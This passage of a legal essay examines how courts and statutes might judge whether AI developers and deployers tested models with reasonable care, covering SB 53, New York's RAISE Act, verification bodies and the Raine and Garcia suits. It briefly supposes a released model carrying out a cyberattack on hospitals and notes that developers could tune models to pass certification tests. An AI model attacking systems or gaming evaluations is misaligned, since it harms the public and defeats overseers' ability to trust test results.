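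Developers' practices vary much more in the details that would matter at a trial. Developers do not all look for the same dangers. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a risk tracked by its framework, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Developers also differ over how long outsiders get with a model before release, how much access they have and what they may publish. Anthropic searches its models' internal activity for signs of misbehaviour, and OpenAI has replayed real conversations to forecast failures, but neither method is common enough yet to count as custom. There is also no agreed failure rate above which a developer should hold a model back.

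An injured person's lawyer can show that reputable developers test for dangerous abilities, but will find it harder to show that they run any particular test or test to any particular depth.

Deployers have even less industry custom to cite. Shops rarely publish how they test their chatbots, so the retailer may not know whether its 400 questions were more or fewer than usual. Developers' practice is a poor substitute because their tests concentrate on weapons and hacking and may not cover limescale at all.

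### Two laboratories

Two hypothetical laboratories, Alder and Birch, sell similar models. Before each release, Alder replays a million old conversations through the new model and has people read the replies about hazardous substances. Birch tests only with a standard set of short questions. A customer tells Birch's new model about two stains, returns to the subject twenty messages later, and gets the bleach answer. A replay would probably have revealed this fault, which the short questions could not have done.

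Alder's practice shows that the test works and what it costs, but it is not a custom, just as one towing line's use of radios was not. If Alder described the method in a system card before Birch's release, Birch could have known about it.

Suppose a replay costs $400,000, including the cost of the delay, and has a 4% chance of finding a serious fault that the short questions missed. If such a fault would cause $20 million of harm, the replay prevents $800,000 of expected harm, twice its cost. Birch was therefore negligent to omit it, even if every laboratory except Alder omits it too.

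Suppose Birch had also paid red-teamers to hold long, untidy conversations with the model, and that these would reveal three-quarters of the faults that a replay finds. The replay would then have only a 1% chance of finding a new fault. It would prevent $200,000 of expected harm, which is less than it costs, so Birch would have taken reasonable care even if it skipped the replay.

Birch would prove little by arguing that Alder had replayed conversations for its last five models without finding a serious fault. Even if the 4% figure is right for each model, there is an 82% chance (0.96⁵) of finding nothing in five attempts.

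On the first set of figures, with no red-teamers, the outcome depends on which rule the court applies.

| Rule | What the court asks | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary American negligence | Was the replay worth its cost, given what Birch should have known? | Birch loses, whatever other laboratories do |
| Customary care, as in American malpractice | Did Birch depart from an established practice? | Birch wins, because replaying is not yet established |
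| *Bolam*, with the condition from *Bolitho* | Do responsible experts support Birch's choice, and can they defend it logically? | Birch wins only if they can explain why short questions were enough |

### Treating AI developers as professionals

Birch would prefer the doctors' rule. Choi thinks it may suit AI developers better than the ordinary rule because methods are changing quickly and AI has too many uses for one standard to fit them all. Programmers have argued for decades about what counts as reasonable software development, with little evidence that any approach is clearly safer than the others. Choi would rather let different methods develop than have courts choose among them too early.

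This would still be a form of negligence liability. Experts would have to testify about what the industry does, which would make its practices more public. A developer would also remain liable for obviously unacceptable conduct, with no need for expert testimony. Choi suggests compiling lists of the worst practices in AI development, as some organisations have begun to do in cybersecurity.

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Chinmayi Sharma proposes requiring engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products. The profession would write technical standards and discipline its own members. Sharma wants engineers to have enough independence to refuse an employer's unsafe requests.

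Unlike medicine, AI development does not yet have a licence or a settled course of training, so a jury could not easily tell whose practice should set the standard of care. Choi doesn't think a profession must have licences, though they could keep out careless amateurs. Each AI professional would probably also need malpractice insurance, which was not available for AI work when Choi wrote in 2024.

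The lack of agreed methods is a more serious problem. Choi treats disagreement among experts as a reason for courts to defer to them. That makes sense in medicine when doctors from two schools of thought have treated patients for years and can show their results. But a laboratory that prefers one six-month-old test to another may have no results to show, so deferring to its choice would protect laboratories that guessed as well as those that used expertise. Choi does see some prospect of agreement, because commercial developers use similar techniques and the field is fairly small.

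If courts relied on industry custom, a handful of competing AI firms would in effect set the standard by which they were judged. If all of them cut the time for red-teaming, the shorter time would become the custom. One firm's lower standard could also spread to the others. The version of OpenAI's framework published in April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, on conditions that included publicly acknowledging the change. Many of the best-qualified expert witnesses also work for these firms or have recently left them.

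Deference to the profession seems most defensible for technical choices, such as whether a replay or a red team is better for finding a fault. It is harder to defend for the decision to release a model, which executives may make for commercial reasons. A professional standard could even help an injured person challenge that decision. If executives overruled safety staff who wanted more testing, as the Raine family alleges, the staff's view would be good evidence of what the profession required.

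### Judging early choices by later knowledge

A trial may take place years after a release. By then everyone knows which fault caused the injury, and testing for it may have become routine, so jurors can easily conclude that the developer should have thought to test for it.

In an experiment published in 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group of people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. They told another group that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and asked whether the city was negligent. Both groups had the same information about the earlier risk. About a quarter of the first group would have taken the precaution, but more than half of the second group thought the city was negligent for not taking it.

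Judges can also make the mistake of judging past conduct by later conditions. Hand wrote in 1932 that an adequate radio "can now be got at small cost", although the tugs had sailed in 1928. Lord Denning was more careful in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). Two men had become paralysed after operations in 1947 because disinfectant had seeped into their anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass containers. Doctors did not know of this danger at the time. "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles," he said, and the men lost their case.

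Dated documents are some protection against hindsight. If Birch released its model in March and Alder first described replaying conversations in June, the jury should not assume Birch knew about Alder's method. A developer can also record which tests it considered and why it rejected some of them. Custom is useful here because it shows what other careful people thought before the accident. This is probably the best argument for the customary-care standard, though a court can consider custom without treating it as decisive.

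### The American Law Institute's project

Courts may soon have more guidance on these questions. The American Law Institute, the private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that writes the Restatements, has started a project on AI. Its Council approved the project in October 2024, according to the institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan are writing the draft.

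The result will be Principles, because there are still too few AI cases to restate. Geistfeld describes the task as working out what existing tort law requires when applied to a new technology. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the project covers bodily injury and property damage, and leaves defamation, privacy and copyright to other projects.

In the Consumer Finance Monitor interview, Geistfeld outlined the opening sections of the draft. The first applies the common law of torts to AI models and systems. The second imposes a duty of reasonable care on anyone who "distributes, provides, or releases" one. The draft will address liability for careless use later. The precautions required will depend on what each firm controls, so the developer of the underlying model would be responsible for its choice of training data.

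Geistfeld also suggested a standard that doesn't depend on industry custom. When an AI agent simply replaces human labour, a court could ask whether it behaved as a reasonable person would have. This is a sensible way to judge the agent's mistake, but it doesn't fully answer whether the deployer tested the agent adequately, because a hospital can test its scheduling agent carefully and still miss an error that no clerk would make.

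The drafters were preparing material for a meeting of advisers in late June 2026. After that meeting, a draft goes to the Institute's Council and then to its members for a vote. Neither body seems to have approved any part of the text by early December 2026. Geistfeld expects the project to take about a decade, though courts sometimes cite preliminary drafts.

The participants include lawyers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, so the worry about firms writing their own standard applies here too. But Choi, Sharma, judges and lawyers who represent injured people also take part. The Institute has good reason to keep this balance, since courts would give a one-sided text little weight.

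### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

English lawyers have moved faster. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its final statement on 7 July 2026. The statement is guidance and does not change the law, but specialist barristers drafted it, and courts have cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

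The Taskforce expects courts deciding breach to use industry guidance and expert evidence as a "useful yardstick". Mandagere (2026) lists the likely questions in *You could be liable for not using AI*, including how the defendant chose and tested its model and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. If a model's behaviour comes from machine learning, courts would look at the data its developers gave it and how they tested its outputs. This is close to the argument that care depends on testing, but it adds training data.

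The Taskforce also thinks a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict how the system would fail. This is more generous to developers than Choi's account of American law, under which only the general type of harm needs to be predictable. It would also give developers a reason to describe the failure as narrowly as possible.

Professionals who use AI face more specific expectations. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, they should test whether a system suits the task, understand its limitations, and keep a person overseeing it. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons warns that following even a widespread market practice will not necessarily protect professionals if a court later finds that practice inadequate.

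The statement is more cautious about developers. Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind the statement, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that firms building narrow applications are more exposed to liability than firms offering general-purpose models. The maker of a tool for reading medical scans may owe patients a duty if it should have known that the tool's errors would be harmful and hard for radiologists to notice. Vos (2026), the senior judge who chairs the Taskforce, said in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* that app developers may well be liable if they market chatbot friends to teenagers without adequate controls on subjects such as self-harm.

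The Taskforce suggests that a firm that sends out updates to fix dangers in its software may be more likely to owe a duty to the people it protects, which could discourage firms from sending them. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* acknowledges this perverse incentive but argues that other considerations outweigh it. A firm that withholds a fix makes an injury more likely, and if a court finds that it owed a duty anyway, the missing update will look like a breach.

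The Taskforce says it is "not impossible" that a developer could be liable for creating a source of danger if it released a model without suitable safeguards, knowing that people could misuse it to cause harm. It expects such cases to be rare, and compares the developer to a knife manufacturer who knows that some knives will be used in violent crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because misuse of a powerful model could do far more widespread damage than a knife. A developer that hosts its model can also add a safeguard or suspend a user the same day, while a manufacturer cannot make a knife safer after selling it.

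## Statutes, official standards and safe harbours

In the case against Birch, the court had to decide for itself whether a set of short questions was enough. A legislature could make that decision easier by requiring certain tests or by naming a standard that counts as reasonable care. A firm that breaks a safety statute may be negligent for that reason alone, while obeying the statute is usually good evidence of care but not a full defence. A legislature can also create a safe harbour, which protects firms that meet stated requirements from some liability.

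### Breaking a statute and obeying one

*Martin v. Herzog* (1920) was a New York case about a car that hit a buggy at night and killed its driver. The buggy had no lights, although a statute required them. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that leaving them off without an excuse was "negligence in itself". Lawyers call this rule negligence per se.

The rule applies only if the legislature meant to prevent the kind of accident that happened and to protect the kind of person who was hurt. In the English case *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner ignored an order to carry animals in pens, and a storm washed the claimant's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the claimant lost because the order was meant to stop disease from spreading.

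Courts also differ over how much a violation proves. According to a Lawfare article on AI liability, they often treat a violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. In California, it creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a careful person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

Suppose a statute required shops to test their chatbots on every hazardous product they sell. If the retailer had not run these tests, the customer who breathed chlorine gas could skip most of the argument about breach. The customer would still have to prove that testing would have prevented the injury.

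Obeying a statute has a weaker effect. A driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog may still be careless, and under the Restatement, a jury may find that a careful person would have done more than the statute required. Legislatures usually set minimum requirements, and do so before anyone knows the facts of a particular accident. Compliance is better evidence of reasonable care when officials have considered the risk that caused the injury, though Wyeth was still held liable in Diana Levine's case even though the FDA had approved its label.

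### California's SB 53

California's main AI safety statute is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The act, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside assessors and decide whether to deploy a model. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

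The act requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so a promise in the framework to run a test becomes a legal duty. Because the act does not itself prescribe any test or any result that a model must achieve, a developer can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. If Alder wrote its replay of old conversations into its framework, it would break the law by skipping the replay, whereas Birch could lawfully skip a replay because it had never promised one.

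SB 53 would not help the customer with damaged lungs. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The definition also excludes risks from information that people can readily find elsewhere, such as the chemistry of bleach. The retailer also has no duties under the act, because it did not train the model.

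The act matters more in a disaster. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can carry out a cyberattack by itself. The developer skips the test to meet a launch date, and the released model attacks a group of hospitals and causes $2 billion in damage. The hospitals sue for negligence and cite the broken promise.

The hospitals would be suing under ordinary negligence law and using the act only to show what care required. It would therefore be a weak reply for the developer to say that only the state's Attorney General can recover the act's penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. The developer's better argument is that a transparency law leaves the standard of care to the courts. The legislature declared that it intended "to create more transparency", but that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable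 risks.

The hospitals would answer that a requirement for a company to follow its own safeguards against cyberattacks is meant to do more than inform the public. They seem to have the better argument about a skipped test, but not about a report published a week late. Even if negligence per se does not apply, the jury could hear that the developer broke a written promise about this very danger.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it evaluated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, so testing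 would have been important evidence of reasonable care but not proof of it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 53 as a less strict successor to SB 1047.

Some critics think SB 53 is too weak to be a benchmark. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify that developers keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. An earlier draft of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement.

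### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In November 2026, the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and large developers can already register with the state.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter version in June 2025, which barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced it with a text much closer to California's law. The amended bill, published by the New York State Senate, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and repeated violations can cost $3 million each.

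The New York text is also clearer about lawsuits. It adds to a developer's other legal duties and does not limit anyone's existing remedies, so a developer cannot use compliance as a complete defence to negligence. But an injured person cannot sue for a violation of the act itself, and a developer can still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with an AI safety law for large developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the law is the first to make these developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The audits begin in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

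Audits would fill part of the gap that critics found in SB 53. They would also give juries a dated account of a developer's testing, which would offer some protection against hindsight. But an auditor who checks compliance can only report whether a developer did what it promised, so Birch could pass every audit if its framework promised only to test with short questions.

All three laws contain a narrow safe harbour. If state officials designate a suitable federal standard, a developer can satisfy part of the state law by meeting it. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that in California and New York this covers only incident reporting, while in Illinois the federal standard must also match the state's rules on risk assessment and audits. In each state, the safe harbour covers a developer's duties to the regulator, and an injured person can still sue.

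### Colorado's lost presumption

Colorado's 2024 AI act came closer to defining reasonable care by procedure. It covered AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment based on characteristics such as race or age. If a deployer ran a risk management programme, assessed the system's likely impact and met the act's other requirements, the law would presume that it had used reasonable care, though the state could rebut that presumption.

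The presumption never took effect. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a law repealing and replacing the act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions. Morrison Foerster (2026) explains that it drops the impact assessments, the risk programmes and the duty of reasonable care. The new law takes effect in January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

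Colorado's 2024 act would have been informative, though less so for injury cases. Only the Attorney General could enforce it, so its presumption of reasonable care would have applied in the state's own cases and not when a customer sued a shop. Even after the repeal, Goodwin expects businesses to use governance frameworks and standards to demonstrate reasonable care (*Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

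### Voluntary standards

The best-known American framework is the AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It groups a firm's work under four headings. The retailer could put someone in charge of the chatbot ("govern"), list the ways it could hurt customers ("map"), count dangerous answers to test questions ("measure"), and block those answers or withdraw the chatbot ("manage").

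This is a sensible order of work, but it would not settle whether 400 questions were enough, because NIST deliberately leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will accept. The framework is therefore most useful against a firm that did nothing under one of the headings. A retailer that never listed the dangers could not easily explain why, since the guidance was free and the list would have taken a day.

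Legislatures can give a voluntary framework more force by referring to it in a statute. Under a Texas law that took effect in January 2026, a firm that the state accuses of certain AI violations has a defence if it found the violation itself, either through testing such as red-teaming or through an internal review while substantially following NIST's guidance for generative AI. The defence covers the state's penalties but not a customer's claim for injuries.

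The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Experts drafted it for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the most powerful models. A developer that signs must evaluate these models for several serious risks, including help with weapons and loss of human control, and must normally have independent outsiders evaluate them too. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of how long evaluators may need, so a developer that cut its testing from months to a week would fall well short of that example.

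Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that sign can rely on it to show that they meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Developers that don't sign must show compliance in some other way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission has been able to enforce these requirements since August 2026.

Whether someone injured in Europe can recover damages depends largely on national law, not on the code. German law, for example, makes a person liable for harm caused by breaking a statute that protects the injured person's interests, a rule similar to negligence per se. Whether the AI Act's testing duties protect individuals in this sense is still open to argument. An American court could treat the code as evidence of what careful developers do, especially if the defendant had signed it.

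Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls, the procedures for who must approve a decision and how it is recorded, are due by 31 January 2027.

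Breaking a voluntary commitment to follow standards is not negligence per se, because no statute requires the firm to keep it. But if all the largest developers adopt the standards, lawyers will cite them as industry custom. The standards could be particularly useful in disputes about release decisions. For example, if they required a written reason whenever executives overruled safety staff, a company that overruled its staff without recording a reason would have difficulty persuading a jury that it had taken their warnings seriously.

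### Ohio's cybersecurity safe harbour

Ohio has a safe harbour that applies to private lawsuits. Since November 2018, a business sued over a data breach has had a defence to tort claims that it failed to use reasonable security. To qualify, it must have and comply with a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as one of NIST's. The requirements vary with the size of the business, its resources and the sensitivity of its data.

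When the publisher of a framework revises it, the law gives the business a year to conform to the new version. A year may be quick enough for passwords and firewalls, but several generations of AI models can appear in that time.

There is little good evidence about whether the law has made data safer. Court decisions that apply the defence seem to be rare, perhaps because so many data breach cases settle. Counting breaches would not answer the question, because criminals' methods changed over the same period and a firm with better security may detect more breaches. Other states, including Utah and Iowa, have adopted similar defences, but this does not show that the defences work.

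Ohio's law also prevents less litigation than its supporters might hope. The parties can still argue about whether a programme "reasonably" conforms, and that argument may need the same expert witnesses as an ordinary negligence case. This problem would be worse for an AI safe harbour, because experts still disagree about how to test a model for deception, whereas security frameworks list fairly settled controls, such as removing a former employee's access.

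### Independent verification bodies

Fathom, a nonprofit, wants specialist bodies to develop the standards for AI. Its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* proposes that a government set safety goals and authorise independent verification organisations, which would employ experts to work out how to measure whether a company had met the goals. Companies could choose to seek certification as evidence that they had met a heightened standard of care.

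Fathom's main argument is that courts decide what reasonable care required only after someone has been hurt, and that neither the judge nor the jury is likely to have relevant expertise. It sympathises with a juror who must decide whether a company chose the right evaluations ten years earlier, when the field was new. By then, developers may learn almost nothing useful about their current models from the verdict. Fathom would prefer experts to keep the standards up to date and give companies a clear way to meet them in advance, though it accepts that injured people still need access to the courts.

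California's SB 813 began as an attempt to connect this idea to liability. According to Pillsbury's explanation to its clients, certification under the 2025 version might have given a developer an affirmative defence, which the developer would have to prove. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source. By January 2026 the bill proposed a state commission on AI standards, and legislators changed it again before the governor signed it on 9 September. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* describes the law as a framework for qualified outsiders to assess models and their safeguards.

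It is not clear that any protection in court survived these changes. If none did, a certificate would be ordinary evidence, which a jury could accept or reject. Other states are at earlier stages. Virginia has ordered a study of verification bodies, and Connecticut's legislature has passed a pilot programme. A draft Ohio bill would give verified developers a rebuttable presumption in court, according to Citizen Portal.

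The legal effect of a certificate would matter a great deal if, for example, a verification body had certified Birch because its short questions met the body's criteria, even though they missed the bleach answer.

| Effect of the certificate | What happens to the customer's claim |
|---|---|
| Evidence of care | The jury weighs the certificate against Birch's failure to replay old conversations |
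| Rebuttable presumption of care | Birch wins on breach unless the customer brings enough evidence that careful testing required more |
| Complete defence | Birch wins if it met the criteria, even if a replay was plainly worth its cost |

Unless the statute also demands stronger proof than usual, a rebuttable presumption that Birch was careful might change little, because the customer already has to prove that Birch was careless. Its main effect might be on the jury, which would hear the judge describe the certificate as something the customer must overcome.

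Making certification a complete defence would change how much a developer tests. In the earlier red-teaming example, reasonable care required three weeks. If the certification criteria required only two, the developer would have no legal reason to pay for the third. If they required six, the developer might not seek certification at all. The criteria would therefore have to be about right, because a jury could no longer hold a certified developer to a higher standard.

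Illinois legislators considered even stronger protection from liability in SB 3444. Under the bill, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, a developer that published a safety protocol, followed it before release and issued a transparency report would be liable for "critical harms" only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Negligence alone would not make such a developer liable, even for a catastrophe. OpenAI backed the bill, while Anthropic supported a rival one. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass.

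### Capture, paperwork and frozen tests

Verification bodies would have expertise that juries lack, but they could come to favour the companies they assess. If developers choose and pay their verifiers, a strict verifier may lose business to a lenient one. Economists studied a similar problem in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

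The experiment supports the criticism of verification, but it also supports verification itself, because honest audits changed what the plants did. It also suggests that how verifiers are paid matters more than stating that they must be independent. The federal FRONTIER Act, a bill that Fathom supports, would license competing verifiers and hold them accountable for how well companies reduce catastrophic risk. That accountability might discourage leniency, but catastrophes are so rare that a careless verifier could keep a perfect record for years. Checking a sample of its assessments, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would reveal a problem sooner.

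AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) warns of a shortage of qualified auditors and of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork without making their products safer. A verifier that lacks specialists is likely to check only whether a developer ran a test and filed the results, because that is much easier than checking whether the test would catch a dangerous fault.

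Standards may also become outdated. Fathom proposes that the law set the goal and let competing verifiers change their tests, which is better than writing one method, such as "400 questions", into a statute. But a developer needs to know what will earn a certificate, and once it knows, it can train or adjust its model to pass. To prevent this, verifiers would have to keep some test questions secret and replace them often, which would give developers less of the certainty that Fathom promises.

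Certification could still be useful even if it gave little protection from lawsuits. Citizen Portal reports that a witness before an Ohio committee expected schools and hospitals to be among the first to prefer verified products, and compared the scheme to Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods for safety. A hospital that cannot examine a model's weights would benefit from a trustworthy report by someone who can. The report would also help in court if it described what the verifier tested, which version of the model it used and what it did not test.

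### A model bill that leaves the judgement to courts

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a bill for states. Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would treat advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Courts would consider the quality of a developer's testing when deciding whether a model was defective.

The bill describes relevant testing in unusual detail. Red-teamers should have enough independence, expertise, time and access to find foreseeable failures. A developer should also test whether people can stop or correct the model in realistic conditions, and repeat its tests after a major change. If it releases a model despite known risks, it should record that decision. A court would ask whether the testing was reasonable for that model and its foreseeable uses, so passing a standard test would not be enough.

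The bill would give developers much less protection than a safe harbour. Compliance with regulations, voluntary standards or industry practice would not by itself defeat a claim. Following the state of the art might not defeat one either, if the model's controls, safeguards or testing fell short of the practices listed in the bill. A developer would have to keep its test results and related records for at least six years, and a court could draw an unfavourable conclusion if the developer failed to produce them.

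This approach keeps the flexibility that a certificate might remove, but it gives developers little advance guidance on how much testing is enough. It also leaves judges and juries with the technical questions that Fathom wants experts to answer. A state could combine the two approaches by allowing a verifier's report as evidence under the bill's factors, without making it decisive.

Besides testing, courts applying the bill would consider whether a person had a genuine capacity to "understand, direct, and countermand" the model's operations. A developer whose model nobody can inspect could have difficulty with the word "understand". But courts would also consider whether operators had enough information about the model's behaviour to recognise risks of harm, and good evaluations and monitoring could provide that information. A hospital might therefore satisfy this part of the bill without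 knowing how its scheduling agent works, as long as its staff could see which patients the agent had moved and put them back in time.

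## Proving inadequate testing in court

State AI laws leave an injured person with most of the case still to prove. The customer who breathed chlorine gas must show that the retailer did not test its chatbot enough and that proper testing would have prevented the injury. The companies hold most of the evidence on both points. As of early December 2026, no American court seems to have decided whether a developer tested a chatbot adequately.

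### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. They blame GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model he used, and say that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week. OpenAI says that GPT-4o passed thorough tests. Its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, which Ramakrishnan quotes, cites "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health" and a published safety scorecard.

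Both accounts could be true, because a large team can run many tests in a week and a model can pass them all. The number of days therefore matters less than what OpenAI had planned to do with the time it cut. The Raines' argument is weak if OpenAI dropped a repeat of tests the model had already passed, but strong if it dropped tests involving long conversations with simulated teenagers in distress. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

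The most useful document would probably be the test plan as it stood before the launch date moved. A jury could compare it with a dated log of the tests OpenAI ran. Jurors would also want to know what counted as passing, and whether OpenAI set that standard before seeing the results. Messages between safety staff and executives should show what the staff asked for and why they didn't get it. An expert could also run the dropped tests on a stored copy of GPT-4o to see what they would have revealed. Without this material, a scorecard does little to show whether the testing was adequate, because it covers only the tests the company chose to run.

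Lawyers in later cases have added to the allegation. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the claim about a single week and quotes an employee saying that the launch party was planned before anyone knew whether the model was safe. That suggests the launch date was fixed, but the timing of the party planning is poor evidence of what the tests found.

The Raines have since added an argument that depends less on test records. Their *First Amended Complaint* accuses OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. Time quotes July 2022 guidelines that required ChatGPT to refuse outright to discuss self-harm. Before GPT-4o's release in May 2024, OpenAI changed them so that the model "should not change or quit the conversation", though it also "must not encourage or enable self-harm". Jay Edelson, the family's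 lawyer, calls these rules contradictory. Jurors can compare two versions of a guideline more easily than they can assess a testing programme. Because of the change, they can also ask specifically whether OpenAI checked how the model behaved under the new rule before millions of people used it.

OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports its argument that the chatbot directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. A jury that found the testing inadequate would still have to decide whether ChatGPT contributed to his death and whether more testing would have changed what it told him.

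### Where the cases stand

In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that twelve suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', proceed together in San Francisco. He paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By July there were about two dozen suits. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, in litigation that could last for years. The families were still waiting for an answer when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* on 1 December.

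State governments may find it easier to raise inadequate testing in court, because a state that sues over misleading claims generally doesn't have to prove that a missing test caused a particular death. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed in October. The states accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe while rushing from one release to the next with too little safety testing.

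The rulings of 2026 have mostly concerned matters other than testing. In April, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt a suit against OpenAI by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that OpenAI wanted the court to defer to a similar case in state court. Seeborg did not consider whether OpenAI had been careless.

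The closest finding of breach comes from a social media case. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts. The verdict shows that jurors are willing to call software design careless. But it concerned features that engineers had chosen to build, whereas jurors in a case about testing would have to judge a company's failure to discover something nobody intended.

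### *Garcia* and the chatbot as a product

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters. She sued Google and the app's maker, Character Technologies, in a federal court in Florida. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its app was a service rather than a product and that users had a constitutional right to receive what the chatbots wrote.

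Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that she allowed the company to invoke its users' free-speech rights but was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. She treated the app as a product because Garcia complained about specific design features. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), product law can cover how a chatbot works but not the ideas it expresses.

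Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case and four related ones. Conway had decided only that Garcia could try to prove her claims, and other courts are free to disagree with that decision. No judge or jury found that the app was defective or that Character Technologies had tested it badly.

In the San Francisco cases, OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is a product, calling it "a software-based service". Courts have split over the same question in suits about social media. One California judge thought Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge considered each feature of several platforms separately.

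Whether ChatGPT is a product affects who has to prove what. Under one of California's tests for defective design, the injured person must prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI would have to produce evidence that the Raines would otherwise have to find.

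Ramakrishnan is open to treating models as products but thinks the approach suits some complaints better than others. California jurors who apply this test must consider the cost and feasibility of a safer alternative design. That makes sense for an instruction not to quit a conversation, because somebody wrote it and could have written something else. The bleach answer, however, came from the training process rather than from anyone's design, and the developer's mistake was failing to look for it. Sharkey thinks a plaintiff can cite poor testing to support a product claim. Ramakrishnan accepts this but fears that talk of design will distract jurors from the testing.

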